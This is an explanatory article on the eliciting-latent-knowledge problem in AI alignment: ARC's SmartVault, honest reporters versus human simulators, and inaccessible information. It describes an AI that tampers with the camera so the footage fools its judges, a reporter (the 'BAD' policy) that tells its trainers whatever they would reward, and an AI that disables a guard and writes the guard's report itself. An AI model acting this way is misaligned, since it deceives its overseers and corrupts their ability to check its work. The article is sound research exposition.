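# Ontology identification and the human-simulator problem in eliciting latent knowledge

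## What was the reporter meant to do?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is a research problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. A model that learns to forecast something may rely on facts that never appear in its forecasts. The problem is how to train the model to report those facts truthfully when asked.

The name comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021. That December, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) proposed a series of training schemes and described a situation in which each would fail. In these failures, the model gives the answer that a person would believe, regardless of what its own calculations imply. The paper traced the hardest cases to ontology identification, the task of matching an AI's model of the world to a human one.

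### Loss, gradient descent and generalisation

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one, developers run it on an example and compute a loss, a single number that grows with the difference between the network's output and the output they wanted. For a network that forecasts video, the loss might measure how much the forecast frames differed from the frames the camera then recorded.

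Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers the loss. For each parameter, it computes whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply, then moves the parameter a small step in the direction that lowers it. Each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the parameters, L is the loss and η is the step size. After enough steps on enough examples, the network usually becomes good at the task.

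The loss here depends only on outputs, so two networks that compute in different ways but give the same outputs on every training example have the same loss. They may still disagree on examples outside the training set, so the training loss doesn't show how a network generalises to such examples. Suppose developers train a network to identify boats, using photographs in which every boat is on water and water appears only in photographs of boats. A network that detects water and one that detects hulls will score equally well on these photographs, but only the second will recognise a boat on a trailer.

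Forecasting well often requires inferring things that the forecast leaves out. Gerlach's event notice *Eliciting latent knowledge*, for a talk by Christiano, gives the example of a video model that infers the positions and velocities of objects because it needs them to predict the next frame. The velocities are latent because the model outputs only frames.

### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues explain the problem through an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with a vast array of sensors and actuators (moving parts that the system controls). The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to combine the actuators to stop a skilled thief, so an AI operates them.

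The core of this AI is the predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage the camera would record if the vault carried out those actions. Many of the sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, but a person can still watch the predicted video and say whether the outcome looks good. So the developers collect these judgements, train another network to imitate them, and search for the action sequence whose predicted video that network scores highest. In the simplest version, the search tries every sequence.

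With a strong enough predictor, the owner gets a defence that no human could have designed. But the actions are scored on the video, while the owner cares about the diamond. One sequence of actions may let a thief take the diamond and leave a convincing fake on the pedestal. Another may put a picture of the undisturbed room in front of the camera. The predictor correctly forecasts footage of a diamond in its place and the judges approve, so the diamond can be lost even when every component works as intended.

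A plan like this can outrank the good ones. Earlier the same year, Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021) had described the failure in more general terms, pointing out that a staged scene can look much better than any future the system could really bring about. Actually defending the diamond might involve a broken door and ten alarming minutes of footage. The picture in front of the lens shows none of that, so a search for the best-looking video will tend to select it, even if the system has no wish to deceive anybody.

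### What the predictor has to represent

According to Christiano and colleagues, the predictor already contains the information that would expose such a plan. Once a picture covers the camera lens, the footage depends on the picture, not the room. A predictor that didn't account for the picture could hardly get the footage right after a long and complicated sequence of actions.

This argument is weak for any single video. A crude predictor that always forecast a quiet room with a diamond in it would also be right about the tampering plan, yet it would contain no knowledge to elicit. The argument depends on the predictor being accurate across many plans, including those where the picture slips or the fake looks slightly wrong. Christiano and colleagues don't formally define knowledge, but their informal tests fit this reading. Some feature of the model's calculation must track the fact reliably,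 and that tracking must be part of the reason the model's loss is low.

The facts at issue are also plain. People understand what it means for a camera to show something other than the room it points at, and they can ask about it without settling what an AI is "trying" to do. Christiano and colleagues restrict the problem to questions like this, which already mean something to people and whose answers would be unambiguous to anyone who understood what had happened. They call this narrow elicitation.

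The owner could install more cameras and have them watch one another, so that a plan would have to defeat all of them at once, or could pay the judges to look harder. Christiano and colleagues think many independent sensors are a good idea but don't want to depend on them. The defence may fail against a sophisticated enough system, and whether it does is a matter of luck that no one can know in advance. Sending in a guard to look only adds one more sensor. In the case that worries them most, the system incapacitates the guard and writes the guard's report itself. They also dislike the arrangement itself, in which an owner keeps buying sensors to protect a diamond from the vault's own AI.

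Another way out is to refuse to build systems that choose plans nobody can understand. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* raises the concern that such systems may work extremely well, which would give somebody a strong incentive to build one anyway.

### Asking the predictor

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" favors asking the predictor directly. It describes the predictor as first working out what is going on, then turning the result into video. The reporter is an extra part that branches off after the first stage. It takes a question in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", and gives an answer instead of a video.

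A truthful reporter changes which plans win. The judges see its answer along with the predicted video, and when the answer is "no" they mark the plan down, however good the video looks. They don't need to know how the thief did it or how the predictor works. Tampering with the camera then no longer improves a plan's score, so the owner can run as powerful a search as she likes. But if the reporter answers wrongly in exactly the cases where the footage fools the judges, tampering will raise a plan's score again.

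ARC also wanted training a model with a reporter to take about as much computation as training it without one, and the model to run about as fast and forecast about as well when nobody asks it anything. Otherwise, developers would still have a commercial reason to leave the reporter out, and removing that reason was a large part of ARC's aim.

Training a reporter requires questions that people can answer reliably. They can't do this for the plans that matter most, because their answers will be wrong if the tampering is good enough to fool them. The baseline scheme, which Christiano and colleagues present as the first thing to try, therefore uses easy cases. A weak AI operates the vault, so people can tell everything that happened from the video and the list of actions. Sometimes it tampers with the camera, but so clumsily that anyone would notice. People answer questions about these scenes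 with confidence, and gradient descent adjusts the reporter until its answers match theirs. The developers then use the reporter on the strong AI's plans and hope it stays honest.

This hope has some basis. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, so the most natural way to answer may be to translate that result into words. Some alternatives are also too implausible to worry about. Christiano and colleagues mention a reporter that answers correctly unless the year is 2022, when it answers "banana", and they expect ordinary regularisation (roughly, a preference in training for less contrived solutions) to eliminate it. They could not dismiss the human simulator, a reporter that predicts what a person watching the footage would believe, because it gives the same answers as an honest reporter on the easy cases.

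### Builder and breaker

ARC tests training schemes with a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a scheme, and the breaker replies with a test case that describes how the predictor might work inside and how the people who answer the training questions reason. The builder describes what an honest reporter would do in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that the same training could produce instead. The builder can then challenge the breaker's account by demanding more detail, looking for a contradiction, or arguing that training would produce the honest reporter after all. If the account survives, the scheme fails and the builder needs a new one.

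The breaker must find a bad answer that is plainly wrong and about something concrete, and the model must know enough to understand the question and tell that the answer is false. A thief quickly swapping the diamond for a fake is a fair test case, but a thief replacing its carbon atoms one by one over many years is not, because people could disagree about whether that is theft.

The story also has to be consistent with what people know about the world. In *My research methodology*, Christiano describes a story of his own in which an AI forecasts by simulating everything at the level of atoms. He found this impossible because the computer running the simulation would sometimes have to be part of the scene it simulates. He kept the underlying worry by giving the AI a coarser model that was still lower-level than human concepts, or simply alien to them, and he could find no contradiction in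 that version.

The breaker never has to show that the story is likely. Christiano wanted a scheme that works regardless of what neural networks learn, how they generalise and how they change with scale, so one counterexample is enough to defeat it. Computer scientists reason in much the same way when they look for a graph on which an algorithm runs slowly. Christiano grants that his version is less rigorous, because nobody can write down a story about the world as completely as a graph. He finds a closer precedent in the early days of modern cryptography, when researchers told informal stories about how somebody might learn a secret and only gradually arrived at exact definitions.

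### Worst cases that may never happen

A natural objection is that this work addresses situations that may never arise. Real networks are messy, and the baseline scheme might work on them. Researchers might then do better to align the systems that exist.

Christiano and colleagues accept that a reporter trained on easy questions might generalise honestly, and they list this among the ways things could turn out fine. They worry that a method that works on human-level AI may stop working soon afterwards, perhaps with little warning, and that if progress is fast there may be no time to invent another. They also think the worst-case problem could be easier to work on, because researchers can test many schemes on paper in the time it takes to implement one. They can test these schemes on very simple imaginary predictors, since a scheme that is supposed to work on every predictor has to work on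 those too.

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Shlegeris (2021) compares this attitude to that of a cryptographer, who designs a private channel on the assumption that an eavesdropper reads every message. The assumption is usually false, but a channel that is safe under it is also safe under milder conditions.

He also draws a distinction that limits what a breaker's victory proves. When a process is optimising against you, even one bad option is a concern because the process will look for it. Gradient descent is not optimising against anyone, so the concern is how common bad models are among those it could produce. Both situations occur in the SmartVault. The search over plans pushes against the judges, so one undetectable way to tamper is a serious problem. When training the reporter, however, describing a possible dishonest reporter shows only that the scheme is not guaranteed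 to work. The scheme might fail anywhere from once in a thousand attempts to nearly every time.

Researchers who discard a scheme at the first plausible failure will sometimes discard one that would have worked, and they may design elaborate schemes to avoid a danger that a few experiments might have shown to be rare. Christiano's answer was to do theoretical and empirical work at the same time. In *My research methodology* he gave perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and only empirical work would matter. He gave a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy with no plausible story of failure, and admitted that his optimism came largely from "a soup of optimistic intuitions". By December he thought there was about a 50% chance that a worst-case solution to the narrower problem of ELK was possible.

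## What is inaccessible information?

In *Inaccessible Information*, published eighteen months before the SmartVault, Christiano (2020) described the same gap between what a model represents and what it outputs. His example is a model that predicts what a person called Alice will say next. Developers can train it by comparing its predictions with her words. To predict well, the model may need a detailed representation of her thoughts, but nobody has a record of those thoughts to train it on. People can probe the representation indirectly, by asking the model what Alice would say in other circumstances, but they can't simply ask it what she is thinking and trust the answer. Christiano calls this kind of information inaccessible.

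### Checking and transfer

Christiano calls information accessible if people can check it using other accessible information. For example, they can wait and see what Alice does. They can also use randomised experiments to check, roughly, what she does under conditions they create, but they can't check what she would do under conditions they can't create. Information can be more or less checkable, but for simplicity he counts it as accessible if people can test it even once during training.

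Information can also become accessible by transfer. If the simplest model that provides some accessible information X also provides Y, then Y is accessible too. For example, if developers train a model to forecast the next minute, hour and day, and the simplest model that does this is an accurate physical simulation, they can run it for a month to get a good monthly forecast. Christiano was doubtful about this kind of transfer. Developers can't check long-range forecasts during training, so only transfer could make them accessible, and he didn't know whether it would.

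In the full definition, accessible information is the smallest set closed under checking and transfer, meaning that neither mechanism, applied to things in the set, produces anything outside it. The set starts with what people can check unaided. It then grows to include whatever they can check with the help of what is already in it, and whatever the simplest models of its contents also provide, until nothing new appears. Information that is never added is inaccessible.

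Christiano pairs each candidate for inaccessible information with something people can know. People know whether they are coughing, but not what is happening in their immune system. They can read a financial statement without knowing how much money they really have, and find an argument convincing when it isn't correct. They can see what is on a computer screen without knowing whether someone has hacked the computer. This last example is very similar to the problem of the camera and the diamond.

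One commenter objected to the idea of transfer because the simplest model might give false answers to questions nobody can check, in which case the information shouldn't be called accessible. Christiano replied that only correct answers count, so a model that gives Neptune's weight as 100 kg has not made Neptune's weight accessible. He then offered a version that he described as more formal but less correct. In this version, each question is a function f that takes a possible world and returns the answer in that world, w is the real world, and R is some way of encoding questions as inputs. Let g be the simplest function that maps R(f) to f(w) for every accessible question f. A further question f* is accessible if g(r*) = f*(w) for some input r*.

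The commenter accepted this but noted that a correct transfer and an incorrect one look the same to people who can't check the answer, so a fact can be accessible even if nobody has grounds to believe the model's output. The definition classifies facts by what training would produce, but it doesn't give developers a test they could run.

Another commenter questioned whether there is always a fact about what Alice is thinking. If nobody can tell even in principle, the question may have no single answer for a training method to find. This is a fair objection to some of the pairs but not to the hacked computer, and ARC's later restriction to narrow elicitation avoids most of it.

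### Intuitions without explanations

A model infers Alice's thoughts from her words much as physicists inferred electrons from the behaviour of larger objects. Predicting what Alice will say may take almost all the work needed to describe her thoughts. The remaining step is to translate the model's internal representation into a description people can understand, but the simplest predictor does not need this step.

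Christiano worries more about intuition-like knowledge than about scientific theories, which are usually very simple. Someone may feel that Alice dislikes them, that a piece of code will be hard to maintain, or that one tower of cards is steadier than another. If asked why, they may only be able to say that such feelings have served them well for many years. A large network could contain many such judgements, and the only justification a person could follow might be their good record of predictions.

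### M, M* and BAD

A model M that reports only accessible facts can answer "What will Alice say next?" but not "Is Alice actually happy?" Christiano supposes there is a related model, M*, that uses all of M's machinery and also explains what is going on in Alice's head. People want M*, but it is by definition more complex than M, because if the simplest model already gave the explanation, the explanation would be accessible by transfer. Training that favours simple models will therefore stop at M unless the loss penalises M for not giving the explanation.

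Developers can easily impose that penalty by demanding correct answers to questions they can check and consistent, plausible answers to the rest. M fails, because inventing a credible, consistent story also takes extra machinery.

Unfortunately M* isn't the only model that passes. Christiano describes another, the instrumental policy, which he labels BAD. Let L(x, y) be the loss when a model gives answer y to input x. Then

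BAD(x) = the answer y for which L(x, y) is lowest.

The developers compute L themselves, so its values are accessible and M's machinery can already predict them. BAD only has to replace each question with "What answer to this would most please the person training me?", while M* needs new machinery that can turn a representation of Alice's psychology into words. The replacement may be much simpler to specify than that machinery, and if so, a preference for simple models favours BAD. Christiano and colleagues compared the lengths of such specifications more carefully in 2021. The human simulator is a narrower version of BAD, for the case where the training labels record what people believe.

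BAD also does at least as well on the loss, provided it predicts the loss accurately. For every input,

L(x, BAD(x)) ≤ L(x, M*(x)),

because BAD always picks the answer with the lowest loss. Suppose Alice is miserable but hides it well. The trainers find "she is happy" believable and give it a loss of 0.1, while "she is miserable" sounds far-fetched and gets 0.6. M* scores 0.6 and BAD scores 0.1. On questions that the trainers can check, the true answer is the one they reward, so BAD gives it and looks honest. If the trainers never penalise a true answer that sounds odd, the two models tie, and the loss gives the developers no way to choose between them.

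This only works if M is strong. A weak model that understands little about its trainers will predict their reactions badly, so BAD may score much worse than M*. Christiano expected that gap to close by the time models reached human level. He granted that consistency checks and long answers complicate the argument, and that people aren't very good at lying. But a model that can predict accessible information can also predict the result of a check, since that result is accessible too.

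M* may need less computation than BAD. BAD has to work out what is true and then what to say about it, so a training process that favoured models using less computation might favour plain reporting. A commenter doubted that the saving was large, because M* also has to work out something about what its questioner wants in order to choose which true things to mention, how precisely, and with what caveats. Christiano's reservation was that preferring simple models seems important to good performance, so developers who instead preferred models using less computation would probably get a less capable system. He was a bit more hopeful about using the model from one stage of training to help check the model at the next.

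### When this becomes dangerous

Christiano thought that inaccessible information becomes a safety problem when three conditions all hold. One is that people care about inaccessible facts. Someone who cared only about living a long time, and whose life expectancy was accessible, could ask an AI which actions would prolong their life and then take them. Christiano doubted that any accessible quantity could capture everything people care about.

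The next condition is that inaccessible information gives a competitive advantage. Here Christiano relied on an argument from his paper *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), which considers a world where unaligned AI controls 1% of the resources and people control 99%. If people split into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI, no group should do worse than the AI, so people should keep 99% of the influence. This assumes that people can copy any strategy an unaligned AI might use and gain a similar amount of flexible influence, meaning influence whose use they can decide later. Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail, beginning with a failure to align AI. He concluded that it wasn't really true but was close enough to be a useful starting point.

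If it held, people wouldn't need to know whether an action would lead to a good world in a thousand years. They could have their AI gather resources and keep them safe while they worked out what they wanted. But they would still have to know which plan really put them in a good position next year, and that may be inaccessible. Christiano illustrated the problem with a company that runs entirely on A/B tests, which give two groups of users different versions of something and compare a measured result. The company would use up every resource it couldn't measure. Its code would become impossible to maintain, it would lose its customers' goodwill, nobody would want to work there, and regulators would pursue it. He feared that people who based their decisions on accessible measurements would lose to more capable AI systems in the same way.

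The remaining condition is that some AI systems can use inaccessible information to pursue ambitious goals that conflict with human flourishing. Otherwise, people would only be missing an opportunity. When the condition holds, there may be a strategy A that fills the world with paperclips and an equally effective strategy A* that leads to human flourishing. If "A leads to paperclips" is accessible and "A* leads to flourishing" isn't, people can't identify A* and so can't use it.

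Christiano argued that people need one particular quantity, human flourishing, to be accessible, whereas an AI could be dangerous if any long-term goal is accessible, as long as gaining influence helps to achieve it. This difference makes the third condition easier to meet, but it doesn't mean that anybody would build such an AI, on purpose or by accident. Christiano left that question to a separate discussion. People might also prevent the harm without matching the AI's abilities. In the 2019 post, he had noted that a large majority can stop a minority from doing something bad.

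One commenter suggested measuring a person's resources instead of their flourishing, by asking how well they could achieve a wide range of goals on average. Anything that improved this average would probably help with the person's real goals too. But the average is itself inaccessible, as the commenter admitted, because it depends on what would happen if the person pursued goals they will never pursue. Christiano agreed that access to it would be progress, but thought it would still miss things like safety and people's ability to deliberate without interference.

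In an interview with Filan (2021), Christiano illustrated what losing would look like by describing a very rich person who gives instructions to subordinates but finds that nothing ever comes of them, and who can't discover what is happening on the ground or whom to hold responsible. He expected people to understand less and less as the world drifted off course. He put the expected loss from failing to align AI at 10% or 20% of humanity's potential, counting every kind of alignment failure and allowing for the chance that none occurs.

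### Amplification and debate

Christiano had been working on a different solution, iterated amplification. In this method, a person answers a hard question with help from copies of an AI, each of which handles part of the question. Developers then train a new AI to produce the team's answers, and that AI becomes the helper in the next round. In a related scheme called debate, two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.

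Both schemes let people judge more than they could on their own. But Christiano didn't think it very plausible that either would be enough by itself, because he expected that they would never bring out some of the AI's knowledge. An AI that advises people on how to flourish mainly needs to judge how good a position an action will leave them in. This depends on which technologies are valuable, what the political situation is, and whether somebody is manipulating them or their surroundings. A model's judgement about these things may depend on internal features that trial and error shaped and validated. If no team of people and assistants could reconstruct that judgement step by step, the next AI in the series wouldn't learn it from them. ARC examined AI help with labelling in 2021 and found a version of the same problem.

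Christiano told a commenter that he hadn't become more pessimistic. He still considered amplification by far the best concrete strategy to scale up, and he was trying to identify its hardest cases, which he suspected would be hard for other strategies too. Rohin Shah, who summarised the post in the *Alignment Newsletter* (2020), wasn't sure the difficulty was as distinct as it looked. Shah often thought of alignment as approximating what a person would say after thinking for a long time, which assumes that human reasoning still works well over long periods. AI reasoning probably would too, and then the main risk would be that an AI applied it to the wrong goal. BAD is still a problem on this view, because it can reason well over any period but applies its reasoning to the wrong goal, pleasing its trainers.

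### Search and design

*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* (Flint, 2020) restates the problem for a world that has machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. People record the planets' positions for a few hundred days and train a network that accurately predicts them far into the future. Flint presumes that the network has in some sense discovered Newton's laws, because they are the most compact way to make the predictions, but nobody can read the laws off its millions or billions of weights. People therefore train it to output an explanation as well. They don't know the true laws, so they can reward it only for accurate predictions and for short, plausible explanations, which may still be false.

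This explains the training problem very clearly, but the laws of gravity may not be inaccessible. If the network proposed a short law, people could check it directly by calculating orbits from it and comparing them with the sky. A commenter also pointed out that astronomers have predicted positions in the sky since ancient times without Newton's laws. The network might have learned similar methods, in which case it would contain no law of gravity to elicit. Requiring more demanding forecasts, such as the planets' distances or how they look from other places, would make this less likely.

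Machine learning searches a large space of possible programs for one whose outputs score well. Flint read Christiano's argument as a compelling case against building sophisticated systems this way, since outputs alone can't show whether a model is honest. People designed aeroplanes, railways and microwaves with an understanding of how the parts worked, and he wanted AI researchers to do more of the same. His follow-up, *Search versus Design*, argued that search doesn't produce things people can take apart and understand. Trust then has to rest on black-box testing alone, which he thought worked only for simple things.

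Christiano replied that search was badly outperforming design in AI, and that nobody yet had competitive designs to learn from. He saw more hope in AI systems that could do the designing themselves, but thought it better for now to prepare for the dangers of search.

A commenter raised a more basic difficulty. Even if researchers design a learning system and understand every part of it, once it has read a book it contains things they didn't put there, which its own learning process found by search. Flint accepted this and distinguished building the AI, which he wanted done by design, from the searching the AI does afterwards to understand the world. The commenter, who was working on an AI architecture with a readable, hand-written learning algorithm, answered that the problem of inaccessible information was still "really really hard" there. This seems right, because Christiano's argument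 depends only on a model having learned facts people can't check, and a well-designed system would learn such facts too. Design might make it easier to look inside the system and tell M* from BAD. Christiano had also suggested that even a crude understanding of a policy might help with this, but he knew of no concrete proposal.

### Is there a price for safety?

A reviewer of Christiano's post accepted the concept but was more pessimistic about what could come of it. Debate relies on what would convince a judge, and imitation-based amplification on what a person would come up with after a certain amount of thought. These are stand-ins for what people want to know, which is how to achieve their goals. An AI that wants paperclips can use everything it knows to reason directly about paperclips, while an aligned AI has to go through the stand-in. The reviewer expected this to make the aligned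 AI perform worse even if the stand-in never misled anyone, and thought any method for unlocking inaccessible information would probably bring a new performance penalty or a new exploitable weakness. The reviewer still saw hope in a period when people had aligned superhuman AI, nobody had deployed a dangerous unaligned one, and the aligned systems could build a defence.

The point about indirection is strong against amplification and debate but weaker against M*. M* reasons the same way M does, and its only extra work is putting the results into words. If that takes little work, an honest model could be nearly as capable as a dishonest one, and the remaining difficulty would be getting training to find it. The reviewer gave no argument that unlocking the information must take a lot of extra work, nor did Christiano have an argument that it wouldn't.

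## How do an honest reporter and a human simulator differ inside?

Comparing an honest reporter with a human simulator requires specifying what each one reads and computes, which depends on how the predictor works. For this comparison, Christiano and colleagues at ARC chose a simple predictor that reasons with a Bayes net.

### Bayes nets

A Bayes net is a diagram of variables, called nodes, with arrows showing which variables depend directly on which others. Each node has a table giving the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of its parents, the nodes that point to it.

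The usual teaching example, which appears in the lecture slides *Bayesian networks*, is a house with an alarm that a burglar or a minor earthquake can set off. Two neighbours, John and Mary, may phone the owner at work when they hear it. So arrows run from "burglary" and "earthquake" to "alarm", and from "alarm" to "John calls" and "Mary calls".

In the tables, a burglary has probability 0.001 and an earthquake 0.002. The alarm rings with probability 0.95 if both happen, 0.94 if only a burglary happens, 0.29 if only an earthquake happens and 0.001 if neither does. John calls with probability 0.90 if the alarm rings and 0.05 if it doesn't. Mary calls with probability 0.70 if the alarm rings and 0.01 if it doesn't.

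To get the probability of any complete state of affairs, multiply one entry from each table:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

For example, the probability that both neighbours call and the alarm rings, with no burglary and no earthquake, is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.001 × 0.999 × 0.998, or about 0.00063. Ten numbers determine the probability of every combination, whereas listing the probabilities directly would take 31.

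A net also allows reasoning from effects back to causes, which is called inference. Suppose both neighbours call. The combinations that include both calls and a burglary have a total probability of about 0.00059, and those with both calls and no burglary about 0.00149. The probability of a burglary is therefore 0.00059 / (0.00059 + 0.00149), or about 0.284, the figure Lascarides (2020) gives in the lecture *Exact Inference in Bayesian Networks*. Two calls make a burglary far more likely, but burglaries are so rare that there probably wasn't one. Exact inference can take impossibly long in large nets, so a realistic predictor would have to approximate it.

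### The predictor's net and a person's net

In ARC's picture of the SmartVault, the predictor's net has the action sequence as a node at the top and the videos from before and after the actions as nodes at the bottom. The hidden nodes in between can represent anything that helps with prediction, from whether the diamond is in the room to the voltage on a particular wire.

To make a forecast, the predictor fixes the first video and the actions at their known values and infers probabilities for everything else, including the second video. Any tampering that explains the forecast must appear in the probabilities of the hidden nodes.

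Christiano and colleagues assume that people also reason with a Bayes net, but a different one. The people who label the training data see the first video, the actions and the second video. They use these to infer probabilities for the hidden nodes in their own net, then answer each question from the relevant nodes. The two nets share the videos and the actions, and perhaps nothing else.

### The direct translator

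ARC wanted a reporter it called the direct translator. Suppose a person's net has a node for the diamond's location, with possible values "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor instead has a node for every position (x, y, z), whose value is whatever is at that position.

The direct translator goes through the positions until it finds the diamond, then sets the person's node to the option that covers that position. It fills in the person's other nodes similarly and answers the question from the nodes the person would have used. When the predictor is uncertain, the translator can convert each possible arrangement of the grid separately and add up the probabilities of those that give the same answer. Christiano and colleagues do this in a short program for the Game of Life, a simulated world made of square cells.

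The pack is harder to translate than the vault because it moves around. A fixed list of positions is enough for the vault's walls, but to find the pack, the translator must first recognise a robber and a pack among the contents of the grid. Even in this easy example, the translator needs to contain some of what a person understands by "robber".

Christiano and colleagues have no precise account of what these translating functions should be in general, or why they should exist. Their intuition is that the predictor's net and the person's net both predict well because their nodes correspond to something real. A translation would then go from the predictor's net to the world, and from the world to the person's net. This is convincing for diamonds, but may not be for vaguer concepts. ARC could put off the general question and begin with cases where the correct translation is obvious.

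### The human simulator

The human simulator takes the first video, the actions and the predictor's forecast of the second video, but doesn't use the grid. It uses a copy of a person's net to infer what that person would from the same evidence, then answers from the values it infers for the nodes.

Both reporters fill in a copy of the person's net and read the answer off it in the same way. The direct translator fills it in with what the person should believe given everything the predictor has inferred, while the human simulator uses what the person would believe after seeing the video and the actions.

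The predictor's inferences about the vault can affect the human simulator's answer only by changing the predicted video. The robber's tampering therefore has no effect on the answer if it doesn't show in that video.

The reporter branches off from the predictor before the predictor has turned its conclusions into video. A direct translator can therefore answer directly from those conclusions, while a human simulator must first turn them into a video and then reason about what the video shows.

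### The maps c and c*

Earlier in 2021, Christiano had put the same comparison into symbols. He wrote a person's model of the world as W = (S, P, Ω, O), where:

- S is the set of possible histories, each a sequence of events.
- P gives the probability of each history. It covers both what is likely at the start (cars are probably on the road, fish in the ocean) and how things change afterwards.
- Ω is the set of possible observations, such as videos.
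- O gives the observation that each history would produce.

A Bayes net is one way to specify P. The AI's model is W′ = (S′, P′, Ω, O′), which has the same possible observations but different histories and probabilities. For example, one model might contain rigid objects, while the other has small parts that can move from one object to another.

A person who observes ω answers a question q as follows:

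HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

Here P(s | O(s) = ω) is the person's probability distribution over histories after ruling out every history that would not have produced ω. The function Answer turns that distribution into words.

The intended reporter needs a map c from S′ to S, which takes a history in the AI's terms and returns the same history in human terms:

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

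With the direct translator, the AI infers what happened using its own model, c converts the result, and then Answer puts it into words.

The human simulator also connects the two models, but by a different route, which Christiano calls c*:

c*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′))

The human simulator takes a history in the AI's terms, works out what the camera would show, and returns the probabilities a person would infer from that footage.

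His example uses a cat instead of the vault's diamond. In REAL′ there is a cat in the room, and in FAKE′ someone has hacked the camera to show a video of a cat. REAL and FAKE describe the same two situations in human terms. People can conceive of a hacked camera even if they couldn't explain the hack.

| What happened | What the camera shows | c gives | c* gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAL′ | a cat | REAL | REAL |
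| FAKE′ | a cat | FAKE | REAL |

The mistake in the last row has two causes. First, c* depends on the history only through the video, so it must give the same answer for any two histories with the same video. Second, people think a cat is a much likelier explanation than a hacked camera, so c* answers REAL for both. If people expected most cameras to be hacked, c* would answer FAKE for both histories and be wrong about the real cat.

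The two maps also treat similar histories differently. Suppose the hack goes slightly wrong and the picture of the cat visibly glitches. The map c sends both this history and FAKE′ to a hacked camera. But c* sends FAKE′ to REAL and the glitching version to something like FAKE, so a tiny change in events reverses its answer. Christiano hoped that training could use this jump, but he found no way to do so.

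### An example with numbers

In an invented case, the predictor forecasts that a plan will end with a video of the diamond on its pedestal. It assigns 90% probability to histories in which a thief has the diamond and is feeding the camera a fake video, and 10% to histories in which the diamond is really there. Both kinds of history produce exactly the same video. A person who sees the video and the list of actions, but doesn't understand the actions, thinks the diamond is 999 times more likely to be there than the video is to be fake.

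The direct translator applies c, which sends the faked histories to "no diamond" and the real ones to "diamond":

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

It answers that there is a 10% chance that the diamond is there.

The human simulator applies c*. Since the video is the same either way, it gives the same probability of a real diamond for both kinds of history, 999/1000:

0.9 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.999 = 0.999

The human simulator answers 99.9% whatever probabilities the predictor itself assigns. If the predictor had given the theft a probability of 99.99%, the translator's answer would have fallen to 0.01%, but the simulator's would still be 99.9%.

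Now suppose the feed contains a visible glitch. The person expects such a glitch in one faked feed in ten, but in only one genuine feed in a million. The odds that the diamond is there, which were 999 to 1, become 999 × 0.000001 to 1 × 0.1, or about 1 to 100. The human simulator now gives the diamond a 1% chance of being there. So it reports every theft that a person would detect, rather than always giving reassuring answers.

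The translator's 10% may also be wrong, because it is only as accurate as the predictor's forecast. The translator can leave things out, too. In Christiano's example, an AI's model includes bacteria but its users' model does not. The map c discards the bacteria, which have no counterpart in the human model, and keeps only that Alice is sick. Christiano first thought such losses would be a severe problem, because the discarded details might matter a great deal. He later tentatively concluded that events people can't understand are a problem only if they have consequences people can understand, and c keeps those consequences.

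### Does the human simulator want to please people?

The forum post *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* argues that the two reporters differ in structure, whatever their aims. A human simulator works out the answer for itself, roughly as a person would, even though it could have looked the answer up in the predictor. Its name can instead suggest a reporter that knows the truth but prefers to tell people what they want to hear.

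The post supports this with a thought experiment that has no predictor. Suppose developers train a network on correct answers to questions that people can answer, then ask it something much harder. It will fail even if its only aim is to answer truthfully, because its training didn't give it the ability to work out the answer. The developers want a predictor because it learns from sensor data, which isn't limited to what people can label. A reporter benefits from this only if it uses what the predictor has learned. On this view, the human simulator belongs to a larger class of reporters that do their own reasoning instead of drawing on the predictor's, some of which may use concepts that no person has.

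Under ARC's rules, a counterexample counts only if the model knows its answer is false. A human simulator can meet this condition because the model includes both the predictor and the reporter. The predictor's nodes represent the theft, even though the reporter answers without consulting them.

A reporter could also make heavy use of the predictor and still be a human simulator. A predictor that forecasts scenes with people in them needs some model of how people think, and the reporter could use that model to work out what viewers would believe. Christiano and colleagues think this reuse is almost inevitable if developers train the predictor and the reporter together. They chose to analyse a simulator with its own model of people because that case requires fewer assumptions and can arise even when the predictor's subject has nothing to do with people. So evidence that a reporter reads the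 predictor's internal state wouldn't show that it is honest, because it might be reading the predictor's model of people.

### Real networks are not Bayes nets

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that no trained network works like this. They expect a real predictor to be a mess of shortcuts, correlations and special-purpose models, with perhaps some deduction and some learning while it runs.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* argues that a training scheme should not fail in a case as simple as a Bayes net. Inference in a Bayes net is a plausible way to reason about some parts of the world some of the time, and nothing about it is contradictory or physically impossible, so it is a fair test case under ARC's rules. In ARC's view, it would also be strange for a scheme to produce honest reporters for messy networks but not for a predictor with neatly separated nodes, where it is fairly clear what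 an honest reporter would do.

This argument is less persuasive if a scheme relies on a feature that real networks have and Bayes nets lack, because its failure on a Bayes net would then not matter in practice. Christiano and colleagues doubt that the messiness of real networks would help, and if anything expect it to make honest reporters harder to train. They allow that it might let a method work on larger networks before failing. In a deliberately simplified example, they imagine a method that works on Bayes nets with up to 10⁹ parameters and on messy networks with up to 10¹², because most of a messy network's parameters don't belong to a single model of the world.

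They were confident that the argument extends to richer probabilistic models, and somewhat less confident that it extends to other kinds of reasoning. They had tried several other simple predictors, including one that makes deductions in propositional logic, and found similar counterexamples each time.

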